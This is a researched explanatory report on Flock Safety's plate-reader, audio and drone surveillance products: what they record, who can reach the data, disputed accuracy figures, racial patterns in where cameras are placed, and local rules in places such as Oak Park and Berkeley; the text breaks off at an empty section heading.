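# Where Flock Safety camera and drone data goes: police, private customers and the rules on access

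## Flock Safety and what BGR reported in June 2026

Flock Safety is an American company that makes cameras, microphones and drones for police and private customers, and runs the software they use to search the data. Its legal name is Flock Group Inc., and it is based in Atlanta. Its best-known product is the automated licence plate reader (ALPR, or LPR in most of Flock's own writing), a camera system that photographs passing vehicles and turns each plate into searchable text. Flock leases its devices to customers, so a town with Flock cameras does not own them.

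Garrett Langley, Matt Feury and Paige Todd founded Flock in 2017. *Meet Flock, the $8 billion startup backed by a16z and Tiger* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Langley, an electrical engineer in metropolitan Atlanta, wondered after a string of break-ins why the local police had so little to work with. The three built a prototype at his kitchen table in three weeks. Their earliest customers were homeowners' associations, which run the common affairs of many American housing developments. These associations still made up more than 40% of the business after four years, and police contracts became the larger part only later.

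Flock has had private customers from the start and still markets to them. The website menu around Flock Safety's *An Important Update on Our Team* has pages for police, prisons, schools, parks and transport agencies; homeowners' associations, blocks of flats and places of worship; and shops, hospitals, banks, hotels, warehouses, builders and factories. Venture capital paid for the expansion. a16z and Tiger Global led several of the funding rounds, and Flock's valuation rose from $3.5 billion in February 2022 to $7.5 billion in March 2025. Flock remains a private company, and Mogg (2026), in *Who Owns Flock Cameras?*, notes that the public does not know who owns it, although many of its investors are known.

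### How a plate read comes about

Each time a vehicle passes an ALPR camera, the system makes a record called a plate read, which contains the text of the plate, an image, the time and the place. The camera usually sits on a pole under a solar panel and photographs the rear of the vehicle. It sends the record over the mobile phone network to cloud storage that Flock rents from Amazon Web Services. According to Flock Safety material attached to a council agenda, the camera erases its own copy once the upload is complete. Flock Safety's *Data Privacy and Access* (2019) explains that police data goes to GovCloud, a part of Amazon's cloud reserved for government work.

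Flock's servers immediately compare each plate read with hotlists, which are lists of wanted plates. Their sources include the FBI's national file of stolen and wanted vehicles, as well as state and local police. If a plate matches, nearby officers get an alert. Most drivers' plates are not on a hotlist, but the reads still go into the database, where somebody may search for them later. Seets (2026), in *What We Know*, an analysis for the Pew Research Center, points out that networked cameras with the right software can reconstruct where a vehicle has been over days or weeks.

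The hunt for the gunman who killed two people at Brown University on 13 December 2025 is an example of the slower use. Police in Providence had little more than a tip about a grey Nissan with Florida plates. They searched the records of more than 70 Flock cameras, Gioino writes, and found that the car had passed 14 times since 1 December. That gave them the plate number, which led them to a car rental and then to the man. The records went back well before anyone had a reason to look for that car, and both the company's admirers and its critics care most about this feature.

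### What BGR reported

On 15 June 2026, the technology site BGR published *Flock Cameras Are Tracking More Than License Plates*, an account of where Flock's data goes. Hively (2026) argues that Flock has expanded beyond its original product and now runs a large searchable data system that some critics see as national mass surveillance.

He writes that Flock's software adds a "vehicle signature" to each plate read, recording the make, body type, colour, damage, and details as small as aftermarket wheels or a roof rack. Buses, trucks and bicycles get signatures too. Drivers and pedestrians also appear in the pictures, and Flock sells "people detection" software to police and private customers, but it denies that its ALPR system recognises faces or identifies people. Under a programme called Drone as First Responder (DFR), users send a docked drone to the location of a 911 call or a plate alert,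 and it streams video back. Flock also sells a listening device called Raven, mainly for detecting gunshots, but markets it for car crashes, fireworks and drag races as well. One advertisement showed Raven raising an alert for "screaming", a word Flock later changed to "distress".

Four products make these records usable. FreeForm accepts searches in ordinary language, FlockOS puts plates, video and sound on one screen, and Flock911 adds the audio and transcripts of emergency calls. Nova, the most extensive, brings in a police department's own case files and dispatch records, along with jail systems, public records and other open sources. Hively is sceptical of Flock's claim that its system cannot track people or vehicles over time. Flock also advertises searches such as "man in blue shirt and cowboy hat" for finding suspects and missing persons.

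The customers he lists are police agencies, schools, private businesses, prisons, residential communities, parks and places of worship.

On safeguards he gives the company some credit. Flock logs every search, and users must enter a public-safety reason for it. Customers can set filters that block searches which the law or their own policy prohibits, and in some states Flock sets these automatically. Agencies may also publish a transparency portal, a web page about their use of the system, and Flock has banned racially charged searches. Against this he puts a long list of abuses and complaints, nearly all of which other people uncovered:

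- Police officers around the country used Flock to stalk women, coworkers and acquaintances, and Flock's internal auditing exposed only a small fraction of the cases. This comes from the Institute for Justice, a law firm that litigates against ALPR searches without a warrant.
- Officers put racial slurs into searches, and agencies ran hundreds of searches aimed at protesters and activist groups. Both findings come from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group.
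- Sheriff's deputies in Texas tracked a woman whom they suspected of having had an abortion, under the pretext of a missing-person case. EFF is again the source.
- Local police had run more than 4,000 searches on behalf of federal authorities by May 2025, by the count of the news site 404 Media.
- Federal and out-of-state agencies kept reaching plate reads in California, Massachusetts, Illinois, Virginia and Washington, where, Hively writes, state law prohibits such sharing.
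- Researchers at Christopher Newport University found that camera locations in Hampton Roads, Virginia, followed lines of race and income. Activists in Oak Park, Illinois, claim that 84% of Flock-related traffic stops there involved Black drivers, and that 40% of the stops were mistakes.

He argues that too many of the safeguards depend on customers policing themselves. Requiring a reason for each search doesn't deter anyone willing to lie, and a log protects people only if someone competent reads it. He also quotes Michael Soyfer, an attorney at the Institute for Justice, who makes the more basic complaint that any officer can look up a person's movements over time without a warrant.

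### What kind of article it is, and what it leaves out

BGR's page data show that it labeled the article a "Mini-Feature" with the intent "Evergreen", meaning it should keep drawing readers for months. The label seems fair, since Hively combines Flock's marketing, research by advocacy groups and other outlets' reporting, and cites no contract, search log or interview that BGR obtained itself. There is nothing wrong with this approach, but the article is only as reliable as its sources, which vary in quality. The product descriptions are based on sales pages, so they cover what a tool can do but not how many customers have switched it on. Hively gives the Oak Park percentages without the number of stops behind them, and says Flock has been more candid than its competitors without offering any comparison.

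Hively also gets two details slightly wrong, though neither affects his description of the data. The $7.5 billion valuation he gives dates from March 2025, and Flock had raised money at a higher one two months before the article was published. He also describes a Super Bowl advertisement in which Flock and the doorbell company Ring together promoted a neighbourhood watch for lost dogs. Amazon, which owns Ring, ran the advertisement to promote a Ring feature, and the backlash to it ended a planned link between Ring and Flock.

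The omissions matter more. For an article that promises to say where the data goes, BGR's *Flock Cameras Are Tracking More Than License Plates* has surprisingly little on when the data ceases to exist. Hively does give limits for sound: Raven saves a three-second clip of an event, and by Flock's account its gunshot detectors hold no more than 50 seconds of audio at a time. He gives no limit for plate reads and none for drone video. For plate reads the information was easy to find. Flock Safety's *Privacy and Ethics Factsheet*, which the city of Westfield, Indiana, hosts on its website, gives a default of 30 days, after which deletion is automatic. (In August 2026 the company announced a cut in that default to seven days and made misuse detection mandatory, as Flock Safety's *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards* sets out.)

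Hively also says little about private customers in the BGR article. She does not explain whether police receive a shop's plate reads, who decides that, or whether the shop can see anything in return. Flock had published its own answer for businesses and other private organisations three weeks earlier, on 22 May. *Who Really Has Access to Your Flock Data?* (Flock Safety, 2026) states that the customer owns the data and that no outside agency sees it unless the customer chooses to share it. The BGR article neither reports nor checks this claim, which needs checking against contracts and cases because Flock is reassuring its own buyers.

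On police access, Hively writes that customers determine their own sharing settings. In the same paragraph, he reports that outsiders had accessed some customers' data even though those customers had explicitly kept it out of Flock's national lookup, the setting that lets enrolled agencies across the country search one another's plate reads. These statements may both be true if the first describes the settings on paper and the second describes what happened in practice, but he does not explain how the outsiders were able to get the data.

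### Communities, customers and cameras

Hively writes in the first sentence that Flock's plate readers are in "more than 12,000 communities", about twice the number the company was claiming. In a January press release, Flock Safety (2026) counted more than 5,000 communities, 4,500 law enforcement agencies and 1,000 businesses. By July the company reported over 6,000 communities, and it gave the Washington Post the same number for a 2 August article, according to the campaign group Young Americans for Liberty.

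The most likely explanation is a mix-up between communities and customers, though this is an inference. *Navajo Law Enforcement Partners with Flock to Bring License Plate Reader Technology* (2026), a Flock Safety press release of 31 July, describes the company as having "more than 12,000 customers". A town whose police department, school, hardware shop and two homeowners' associations all pay for Flock cameras is one community but five customers, so the two figures could easily both be right. Hively could not have taken the number from this release, which came out six weeks after his article, but Flock may well have used the phrase earlier.

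If 12,000 is the number of customers, more than half of them are not police, which BGR's wording obscures. OPB's *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras* (2026) and SlashGear's *How Many Flock Cameras Are In The US?* both put the number of police agencies at a little over 5,000, which would leave about 7,000 other customers. The January release counted only 1,000 businesses, so homeowners' associations, schools and similar customers would have to make up most of the rest, unless Flock changed its way of counting between the two releases. The July release has no breakdown that would settle this. Non-police customers also don't necessarily have most of the cameras, since a city may lease hundreds and a housing development two.

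The camera count is better supported, because people outside the company have tried to check it. Flock told the news site Axios in August that it had over 120,000 cameras in the country (*Behind the massive blowback against Flock cameras*, 2026). The DeFlock map, which volunteers compile by mapping ALPRs from the street, gives a somewhat lower figure. On 20 August it showed 133,607 readers of all brands, of which about 82%, or 110,000, were Flock's. SlashGear warns that such maps are probably incomplete. Seets, who also used crowdsourced map data, found more than 100,000. DeFlock The USA's *Flock's Camera Count Was Roughly Right* (2026) examined a researcher's dataset that had produced a much larger number, and found that the excess consisted of devices Flock never built. The dataset had 123,638 Flock cameras in service, plus 15,807 acoustic sensors. DeFlock The USA campaigns against Flock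 and had reason to prefer the larger number, so its agreement with the company is strong evidence.

The number of plate scans is a better measure of scale than any of these. In the same Washington Post article, Flock put the volume at roughly 20 billion scans a month, or around 5,500 a day for each of its 120,000 cameras. If most customers kept the default 30-day retention period, Flock's servers held something like 20 billion scans at any time in the summer of 2026.

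### The company in December 2026

Flock now has far fewer staff than when Hively wrote about it, although money was coming in fast in the first half of the year. Gioino reported in August that it had raised $500 million in a round disclosed in April, at a valuation of $8.3 billion (Axios has $8.4 billion), and that its annual recurring revenue had passed $500 million. She also cited a San Francisco Standard count of 82 contracts that customers had ended between August 2021 and May 2026, 39 of them in the last five months of that period. Langley replied that Flock was adding customers ten times as fast as it was losing them. Gioino gives no figures to support his claim, but it could be true, since 82 is under 1% of 12,000, although losing a city contract probably costs Flock far more than losing a homeowners' association. *Flock is laying off 28% of its staff* (Primack, 2026) reports that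 voluntary departures in October reduced a staff of around 1,600 by 18%, and that on 2 December Flock told employees it would lay off about 28% of those who remained. A notice to Georgia labour officials lists 391 jobs out of 1,409. ABC News' *Flock Safety cuts 28% of workforce, vows new safeguards* (2026), a story from the local outlet Now Georgia, links the cuts to slower growth than expected in 2026. Flock was still growing, so Langley's claim may have been true when he made it. The company did not name police misuse of its cameras as a reason for the cuts, but it plans to release a product against such misuse within weeks. It also plans to run its drone business, the fastest-growing part of the company, as a separate brand called Aerodome.

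## What the cameras record: plates, vehicle features, people and sound

When a blue hatchback with a roof rack and a cracked tail light drives past a Flock plate reader, the camera photographs it from behind. Flock says this works for cars travelling at up to 100 miles an hour and up to 75 feet away, by day or night. What police can later do with the record depends on what software extracts from the picture.

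### From photograph to alert

Software has to find the plate in a picture before it can read it. Traditional systems locate the plate, split it into separate characters and then recognise each one, according to *Video-Based Vehicle Surveillance in the Wild* (Parsa, Li and colleagues, 2025). Newer neural networks, programs trained on many example pictures, can read the whole plate at once. Flock trains its models on plates from all 50 states, including designs with small or stacked characters. Garrett Langley, Flock's chief executive, wrote in the company's August announcement that it retrains them every week because the designs keep changing.

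The software also gives each reading a confidence score, an estimate of how likely the text is to be right. Langley writes that low-scoring readings are flagged and never sent to officers as alerts. He doesn't say what counts as a low score.

The vehicle signature comes from the same photograph. After the record reaches Flock's servers over the mobile network, both the plate number and the issuing state have to match a hotlist entry, because two states can issue the same plate number. After an ALPR alert, police in Colorado ordered Brittany Gilliam and her family out of their car at gunpoint and handcuffed them. The officers noticed only afterward that the alert was for a motorcycle with Montana plates, while Gilliam was driving an SUV with Colorado plates.

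If the hatchback is on a hotlist, police get an alert within seconds, according to the Village of Oak Park's *Automated License Plate Readers*. An officer is supposed to confirm the plate by eye. The Roseville Police Department in California also requires a dispatcher to compare the picture with the hotlist entry and ask the agency that made the entry, by phone, whether it still wants the car. An officer who finds the car must then read the plate and repeat it to the dispatcher before stopping anyone.

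Whether or not there is an alert, the hatchback has now left a record. Gilliam's case and the best list of what such a record holds both come from The Innocence Project and the Center on Race, Inequality, and the Law's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026). The two groups filed it with a federal appeals court in support of two drivers who are suing the city of Norfolk, Virginia, over its Flock cameras. They are advocates, but they took the vehicle features from Flock's own website. Together with the details Flock gives elsewhere, a record holds:

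- the photograph, the time and the place;
- the plate text with its confidence score, the issuing state, and whether the plate is standard, temporary or missing;
- the make, model, body type and colour;
- damage and modifications, such as a broken tail light or custom rims;
- trailers, racks, decals, window stickers and other accessories.

Stickers are the odd item here. A plate says nothing about the driver's politics or religion, but a sticker often does.

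### Searching without a plate

Vehicle features are useful because witnesses rarely remember a plate. If a witness saw a blue hatchback with a roof rack and a cracked tail light leave a certain street around nine o'clock, an officer can search the nearest cameras for blue hatchbacks with roof racks at about that time. That might return a few dozen pictures. If one of them shows the cracked tail light, the officer can read the plate and search for it on every other camera the department has access to.

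Flock advertises searches such as "red pickup with a dog in the bed", so the search evidently works on the rest of the picture as well as the vehicle.

The accuracy figures that Flock quotes are for plates and alerts, not for vehicle features such as make and model, which may be harder to recognise. Parsa and colleagues tested general-purpose AI models on both tasks using smartphone video. The models got 91.67% of plates right but only 66.67% of makes and models. On a second, public dataset, the figures were 83.05% and 61.07%. These numbers don't apply to Flock, because a fixed camera with software built for the job should do better than a phone. But makes and models may well be harder than plates for Flock too, since many cars look alike and every plate is meant to be unique.

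A feature search also returns every other car of the same kind. After a drive-by shooting in Detroit, witnesses described a Dodge Charger, and police looked up the Chargers that ALPR cameras had recorded in the area. A camera had photographed Isoke Robinson's Charger two miles from the shooting. Police handcuffed her, put her two-year-old son in a patrol car and kept her car for three weeks. The car in the shooting had no fog lights, while hers had both. The Innocence Project and the Center on Race, Inequality, and the Law recount the case but do not name the maker of the cameras. The software had recognised her car correctly, and the police would have seen the difference if they had compared it with the description.

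### How people get into the data

Flock's plate readers are aimed at roads but also photograph people, and how many depends on the installation. Roseville Police Department points its cameras at the rear of passing vehicles and away from parks and playgrounds. This keeps most drivers' faces out of the pictures, but not people crossing the road behind a car. Flock's software also makes signatures for bicycles, BGR reported. Because a bicycle has no number plate or roof, a photograph of one mostly shows its rider.

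Flock Safety's *Oak Park IL PD*, the transparency portal for a village next to Chicago, listed "License Plates, Vehicles" under what the system detects. It listed facial recognition, people, gender and race under what the system does not detect. This can be accurate and still mislead residents, because it describes the labels that software attaches to a picture, and a pedestrian the software doesn't label still appears in the picture.

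Flock also sells the Condor, a video camera designed to track people. Its motorised mount lets it turn and tilt, and it can zoom in on faces or the screen of a phone in somebody's hand. It can detect a person and follow them automatically, or an operator can steer it. Its video can show where a person walked, whom they met and what they were carrying, whereas a plate reader makes a still record of one moment.

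The argument over whether Flock "tracks people" often confuses three things that software can do with a person in a picture. It can detect them, which means distinguishing a human shape from, for example, a car. It can describe them by clothing or other visible features. It can also identify them, as face recognition does by comparing a face with stored faces of known people. The Condor detects people, and Flock's search tools accept descriptions of them.

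Flock denies that its ALPR system recognises faces or identifies people. The denial covers only identification, and only by plate readers, so it does not settle what other Flock products do. Zooming in on a face is not the same as recognising it, but anyone using another company's software to identify the person would need a sharp picture of their face.

The denial also matters less than it seems to, because police can use a plate to find the name of a vehicle's owner. Officers in the village of Oak Park can do this from the patrol car, as Barnhart (2024), who chaired the citizens' committee that oversees the Oak Park police, pointed out to the village board in *May 2024 Flock Analysis*. The village told residents that Flock captures no names or phone numbers, which may be true of the record itself.

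A plate may still lead police to the wrong person, since the owner isn't always the driver and most people near a crime have nothing to do with it. In Columbine Valley, Colorado, an officer accused Chrisanna Elser of stealing a package. He had Flock footage of her vehicle in the area and a doorbell video of someone who looked roughly like her. She had been visiting her tailor. The officer refused to watch the dashboard video she offered him, and the police dropped the charge only after she collected the evidence herself and wrote to them.

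### Sound

Raven, Flock's listening device, checks sound in five-second pieces. When its software recognises a gunshot, the device estimates where the shot came from and alerts police. In San Jose, California, only half of Raven's alerts in early 2023 were for real gunfire, but the share rose to 81% by July of that year after Flock recalibrated the sensors. The saved clip lasts only three seconds, but a gunshot detector may hold 50 seconds of sound at a time, which is long enough to contain a conversation. BGR warns that holding it could break some states' privacy laws. The bigger dispute was about a "distress" feature, announced in October 2025, that would have made Raven react to human voices as well as to bangs and engines. Flock dropped the plan because of a public backlash in July 2026, a month after BGR's article came out.

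### How often the cameras get it wrong

Two figures for the accuracy of Flock's alerts differ widely. Langley wrote in August 2026 that Flock's safeguards result in fewer than 9 human-reported errors per million alerts. Police in Roseville checked 1,427 alerts from 2023 and 2024 and found that 1,011 of them, or 71%, came from misread plates and the other 416 were correct.

Flock responded that Roseville had older hardware and rear-facing cameras that stood higher and farther away than the company recommends (Carscoops, 2026). This is plausible, and if it's right, Roseville is a poor guide to other towns. But it does little to defend the system Roseville was using. Internal emails show that Flock's engineers had been trying to fix recurring accuracy problems with the cameras there.

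Bad installation can't explain the whole gap, because the two figures count different errors. Both are fractions of alerts, but Roseville checked every alert in the batch and counted each wrong one, while Flock counts only the errors that somebody reported. If a dispatcher sees that the picture doesn't match the hotlist entry and dismisses the alert without reporting it, Flock doesn't count it as an error. Langley's figure is therefore a rate of complaints and doesn't measure the chance that an alert is wrong. If all 1,011 of Roseville's misreads had gone into Flock's tally, the company would have needed about 112 million alerts to stay below 9 errors per million. Langley gives neither the number of alerts nor the period.

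Neither figure is the share of plates that the cameras misread. For that there are several estimates:

| Source of the figure | Plates read correctly |
|---|---|
| Flock spokesperson, to Business Insider | "high 90 percentiles" |
| Flock claim that the Institute for Justice examines | 93% |
| Flock representative at a council meeting in Coralville, Iowa, 2025 | about 90% |
| Test of Flock's Falcon camera by the research firm IPVM, 2021 | 90% |

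Flock disputes the IPVM test and stopped selling the firm cameras to test.

A camera that reads 93% of plates correctly can be expected to send mostly false alerts when wanted cars are rare. In an invented example, five million cars pass, and 100 of them are on a hotlist. The cameras read 93 of those correctly and send 93 good alerts. They also misread 7% of all the cars, or 350,000. If one in 1,500 of these misreadings happens to match a plate on the hotlist, the cameras send 233 false alerts, and 71% of all the alerts are wrong. Roseville's finding is therefore compatible with Flock's claims about reading plates, but not with the idea that alerts are almost never wrong.

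Langley says Flock has a confidence filter, which should reduce false alerts. He was describing the system as of 2026, so the filter may have been weaker or absent when Roseville's alerts went out. Alternatively, the alerts may have passed the filter, since software can assign high confidence to a wrong answer.

The Institute for Justice (2026) calculates that 93% accuracy implies well over a billion errors in 20 billion monthly readings. The institute represents the two drivers suing Norfolk and has an interest in a large number, but its arithmetic is sound. Dirt, plate frames and similar characters, such as 0 and O or 2 and 7, cause some of the errors. Most misreadings will never affect anyone, but they stay in the database under the wrong plate until deletion, so a search for the real plate can miss the car and a search for someone else's plate can turn it up. Roseville's police stress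 that their 71% applies to alerts, not searches. That's a fair distinction because an officer who searches can look at the picture, but searches use the same readings.

The effect of a false alert on a driver depends on the people who receive it. Roseville reports that none of its misreads led to a stop or an arrest. In Toledo, Ohio, in 2024, police stopped Brandon Upchurch because Flock had misread his plate as that of a stolen vehicle, and an officer set a dog on him as he got out of his truck. Police soon learned that the truck was his but still charged him with resisting arrest. He was not convicted. The bites left him unable to work as a forklift driver, and he lost his job and then his home.

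Better cameras would not prevent most such cases. Among the cases the Institute for Justice found, about a third of the mistakes were machine errors. In the rest, officers had entered wrong information or misunderstood what they saw. A Los Angeles audit of 210.5 million plate reads over two months found 161 people whose plates the cameras had read correctly but whose cars were not stolen. 404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People* links the audit to the department's decision to let its Flock contract expire.

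The wrongful stop that prompted Langley's explanation was also of this kind. Schneier on Security's *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras* (2026) recounts that police stopped a motoring journalist because his plate matched a hotlist entry that contained only part of a plate. Alerts on partial plates are useful because witnesses often catch only part of a plate, but they will inevitably flag some innocent drivers. Much of Langley's reply is about confidence scores, which don't correct for an incomplete hotlist entry.

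### Whose cars the cameras record

A plate reader photographs every car that passes, so its location determines whose movements end up in the database. Agencies seldom publish these locations, but in November 2025 a federal judge in the Norfolk lawsuit unsealed a spreadsheet listing the locations of 614 Flock cameras in Hampton Roads, the coastal region of Virginia around Norfolk.

*Surveillance Inequality* (Keener, Finn and Baird, 2026), the Christopher Newport University study that BGR cites, mapped these cameras by census tract, a small area for which the census publishes race and poverty figures. Majority-Black tracts had four times as many cameras as majority-white ones, and high-poverty areas had more than twice as many as low-poverty areas, according to WHRO's *Flock cameras in Hampton Roads surveil Black communities more intensely* (2026). Eight of the ten tracts with the most cameras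 were majority Black. Within Norfolk, the difference was smaller when measured by the share of tracts with at least one camera, which was 72% for majority-Black tracts and 52% for majority-white tracts.

The densest cluster of cameras surrounds Norfolk State University, a historically Black university. The Spartan Echo's *Norfolk State’s campus is encircled by license plate readers* (2026) counts 17 cameras around Norfolk State, about five within a few blocks of Old Dominion University and about two near the entrances of Christopher Newport University.

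Police in the region say they place cameras where crime is. Steve Drew, the police chief of Newport News, told WHRO that cameras are expensive and that he has to put them where violence and calls for service are highest. Keener replies that crime data partly reflects where police have looked before, so using it to place cameras can repeat old biases. The study's descriptive statistics establish the pattern but can't show whether race, crime, traffic or road layout caused it, and the study doesn't address what the agencies intended. It also counts cameras rather than drivers, and some of the cars that pass a camera in a Black neighbourhood belong to people from elsewhere. Whatever the reason for the placement, someone who lives beside several cameras will still appear in the database far more often than someone in one of the many white tracts of Chesapeake and Virginia Beach that have none.

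BGR's other example, Oak Park, concerns traffic stops rather than sites, and the evidence is much weaker. BGR's percentages come from *Research and insights* by Freedom to Thrive Oak Park, a local group that campaigned to end the village's Flock contract. The group studied the first ten months of the village's eight Flock cameras and reported that 84% of drivers in Flock stops were Black, compared with 53% in all Oak Park traffic stops in 2022 and 19% of the village's residents. The 53% is the better comparison because most of the drivers in the Flock stops did not live in Oak Park.

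BGR left out the number of stops, but Barnhart's memo gives a total for August 2022 to April 2024, which includes the group's ten months. In that period the cameras scanned over 5 million plates and the police reported 37 stops. The 84% is therefore based on at most 37 stops, and probably fewer. Over the whole period the Black share was 76%.

The group's claim that 40% of stops were mistakes holds up. BGR's description of such mistakes as "a common problem with ALPRs" suggests that the cameras had misread plates, but Barnhart found that 15 of the 32 stops for stolen cars were wrong because the state's database was out of date. The owners had their cars back, or police had recovered them, and nobody had removed the entries. Everyone in 14 of the 15 cars was Black, and police did not record race in the other case. If Black drivers made up 53% of such stops, as they do of traffic stops in general,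 all 14 would be Black by chance about once in 7,000 tries. Chance is therefore a poor explanation, but 15 stops are too few to show the cause.

Barnhart's committee recommended cancelling the contract. But the trustees voted 4–3 to keep it, with limits on which crimes the police could use it for, the Wednesday Journal (2024) reported. By September 2025, Flock's portal for Oak Park listed no cameras.

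## What the drones record and who receives it

A drone can fly to a car or person and follow them, unlike a plate reader on a pole, which records whatever passes it. Flock entered the drone business in October 2024, when it bought Aerodome for roughly $300 million, according to the trade site DroneXL (2026). Aerodome made software for flying other companies' drones, many of them from the Chinese manufacturer DJI. A year later Flock announced its own drone, the Alpha, which it designs and assembles in Atlanta. By August 2026 Flock had more than 200 drone customers, including police departments and private companies, a spokesperson told the technology site TechSpot.

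### The aircraft and its pilot

The Alpha drone sits in a climate-controlled dock, usually on the roof of a police or fire station. According to Flock Safety's *Automated Air Support. Eyes on Scene in Seconds*, it has a top speed of 60 miles an hour and a radius of 4 miles, so one dock covers about 50 square miles. It can fly for up to 45 minutes. When it lands, the dock swaps the battery, and the drone can leave again in under 90 seconds.

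The camera head combines ordinary zoom cameras that also work in low light, a thermal camera, and a laser that measures distance. The thermal camera can find a lost hiker at night or, just as well, follow someone who doesn't know a drone is there.

The pilot flies the drone from a screen, often miles away. Flock's contract with the City of Everett, Washington, includes the drone, a dock, a radar unit and software for remote piloting. Pilots must normally keep a drone in sight, so police need a waiver from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to fly this way. The FAA made these waivers easier to get in May 2025, and by February 2026 more than 1,000 public safety agencies had one.

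### One flight

A flight can begin with a 911 call, a plate alert, a gunshot alert or an operator's own decision, according to Flock Safety's *Flock DFR*. The drone flies to the coordinates of the call or alert. Flock Safety advertises that the drone can be in the air before a dispatcher has sent anyone.

Plate alerts are harder because the coordinates show where the car was when it passed the camera, so the drone still has to find it. In the October 2025 announcement of the Alpha (Flock Safety, 2025), Lieutenant Tim Fecht of the Dunwoody police, near Atlanta, said that an analyst sees the alert, sends a drone within seconds from the same software, and follows the car while directing patrol officers towards it.

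Dispatchers and responding officers receive the live video, and analysts can watch it in FlockOS. After the flight, the software produces a flight log and a report. The police department's own rules determine what happens to the stored video.

Other agencies may also be able to watch. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Massachusetts obtained a Flock training video that shows how one department can give another access to its video system, including live footage. Stanley (2025) describes the setting in *Flock Can Share Driver-Surveillance Data Even When Police Departments Opt Out* but doesn't establish whether it covers drone video.

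### Reading plates from 2,000 feet

Flock claims that the Alpha can read a plate from 2,000 feet away. The figure appears in the 2025 announcement and in Flock Safety's *The Most Powerful Drone as First Responder System Ever Built*, which gives the range as "up to 2,000 feet". But DroneXL found that Flock's pages for the wider Aerodome system gave 1,000 feet. The difference may be due to the aircraft, since Aerodome's software also flies drones with other cameras. As of June 2026, nobody outside the company had published a test of either figure.

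If the claim is right, the Alpha can read plates from 2,000 feet away, about 27 times the maximum range of Flock's fixed cameras, which is 75 feet. The drone flies at about 400 feet, so a car at that distance would be more than a third of a mile away along the ground, and its driver would have little chance of noticing the drone.

A drone operator can zoom in on one car and read its plate off the screen, or license plate reader (LPR) software can turn every plate in view into searchable text. Flock sells drones that can do both. EFF's *That Drone in the Sky Could Be Tracking Your Car* (2025) reported that Rahul Sidhu, Flock's vice-president of aviation, told potential police customers that the company's drones "are flying LPR cameras as well". Not every Flock drone ran the feature at the time, but police in Redondo Beach, California, planned to activate it.

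EFF warns that a drone on its way to any call could log every car beneath its flight path and add the records to databases that are already too large. It is unclear from EFF's reporting and Flock's announcements whether drone plate reads enter the same searchable database as those from fixed cameras, and Flock declined to answer EFF's questions about it. The two systems are connected, since a plate alert can launch a drone, but that doesn't prove that the drone's records enter the fixed-camera database. A city could clarify this in its contract by stating whether drone plate reading is on, whether it runs in transit and where the reads go.

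### Berkeley's rules for its drones

Berkeley, California, drew up detailed rules before deciding whether to buy Flock drones. Under City of Berkeley's *Public Safety Technology* (2026), a proposal for the council's March meeting, police would have installed two docks on the roof of the Public Safety Building. They would have started with DJI drones and replaced them with an Alpha within two years. The draft policy on drone data had these main rules:

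- On the way to a call, the camera faces the horizon. It turns towards the scene only on arrival.
- The drone collects video, infrared images and flight data such as altitude, and carries no face recognition software.
- Police share footage with other police agencies case by case for an active investigation, or in response to a warrant or court order.
- Police should delete footage within 60 days unless it has value as evidence.

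The city also planned to store the footage on Evidence.com, which belongs to Flock's competitor Axon, so a Flock drone's video doesn't have to be stored by Flock. Analysts would still have watched it live in FlockOS. Flight paths would have appeared on a public website about an hour after the drone docked, according to Berkeley Police Department's *Public Safety Technology Update* (2026).

The horizon rule offers real protection, but less than the city suggested. According to the draft, the rule prevents ground recording, but a camera levelled at the horizon still captures distant ground in the lower half of its picture. The draft also does not require the camera to stop recording in transit. For the flight home, it has no horizon rule, only a general duty to turn cameras away from private spaces when they are not in use for a permitted purpose.

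According to the city's report on the purchase, all footage goes to Evidence.com, but under the draft policy only footage with value as evidence goes to the evidence database. The policy doesn't specify where the rest would be stored for up to 60 days.

The draft policy leaves a bigger gap on license plate reads, which it never mentions. A limit to video and flight data seems to exclude them, but software can extract plate numbers from video after the flight. Police could argue that this is analysis of data they were allowed to collect.

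Berkeley's Police Accountability Board, the civilian body that oversees the police department, was more worried about the combination of tools. Its *Police Accountability Board Recommendations to Council* (2026) warned that one company's platform could identify a car by its plate, pull up nearby camera footage and send a drone to track the car in real time. The board knew of no assessment that covered these abilities together. It wanted a trial limited to certain kinds of call, a supervisor's approval for most launches and monthly audits instead of one every two years.

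The board also asked for faster deletion of footage. Most of the purposes police gave for the drones, such as checking whether a call needs an officer, require only live video. Federal immigration authorities also can't get deleted footage, even with a valid warrant. This seems to be the board's strongest argument, because a rule on sharing can't override a warrant.

Berkeley's council approved rules for using the technology, with amendments, but did not buy the drones. In May it extended the plate reader contract by up to a year and sent the drones to competitive bidding, according to The Berkeley Scanner's *Berkeley extends Flock camera contract; drones postponed* (2026). In Stockton, California, the council voted 7–0 for a $3.15 million expansion of its Flock contract that added drones, despite more than an hour of public opposition, Stocktonia (2026) reported.

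### Drones for private security

Since September 2025, Flock has also offered its drones to businesses, under the name Drone as Automated Security. Flock Safety (2025) lists warehouses, hospitals, ports and shopping centres as possible customers. When a camera or alarm raises an alert, a security worker clicks a button, and the drone flies itself to the spot and sends back live and thermal video. The business can also connect the drone to plate reader alerts through FlockOS.

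The business's security team sees the video, and police may see it at the same time. MIT Technology Review's *Shoplifters could soon be chased down by drones* (2025) reports that the feed could go automatically to police departments. Flock Safety advises customers to define who may view or share footage, so the business decides.

Keith Kauffman, a former police chief who directs Flock's drone programme, gave the magazine the example of a drone following shoplifters as they leave a store on foot. If they get into a car, he said, the operator clicks a button and the drone follows the car. At the time, Flock had not signed a contract with any large retailer. The only private customer Kauffman named was Morning Star, a tomato processor that uses drones to guard its distribution sites.

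Stanley, who writes for the ACLU, has little objection to a rancher or factory owner flying a drone over their own land, apart from the risk of filming the neighbours. He objects to shops using drones to chase suspects into town. Store guards don't usually pursue people by car, and he argues that drones would let them do something similar, which should be a job for the police. By Flock's own figures, one dock covers a radius of roughly 3.5 miles, or 38 square miles, so a drone could follow someone far beyond a shop's property. A business could choose to use the system's geofencing to keep the drone over its own land.

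Rebecca Williams, also of the ACLU, told MIT Technology Review that government agencies can buy private data they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain, and that she expects Flock's expansion into private security to make this worse. Her argument is about what the law permits, and the magazine reports no case of an agency buying drone video from a Flock customer. Security Systems News' *Flock Safety launches scalable drone security solution for private sector* quotes Sidhu as saying that doubts about the product "usually give way to the value of safer campuses, warehouses and workplaces", which doesn't address either objection.

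### Faster response and its price

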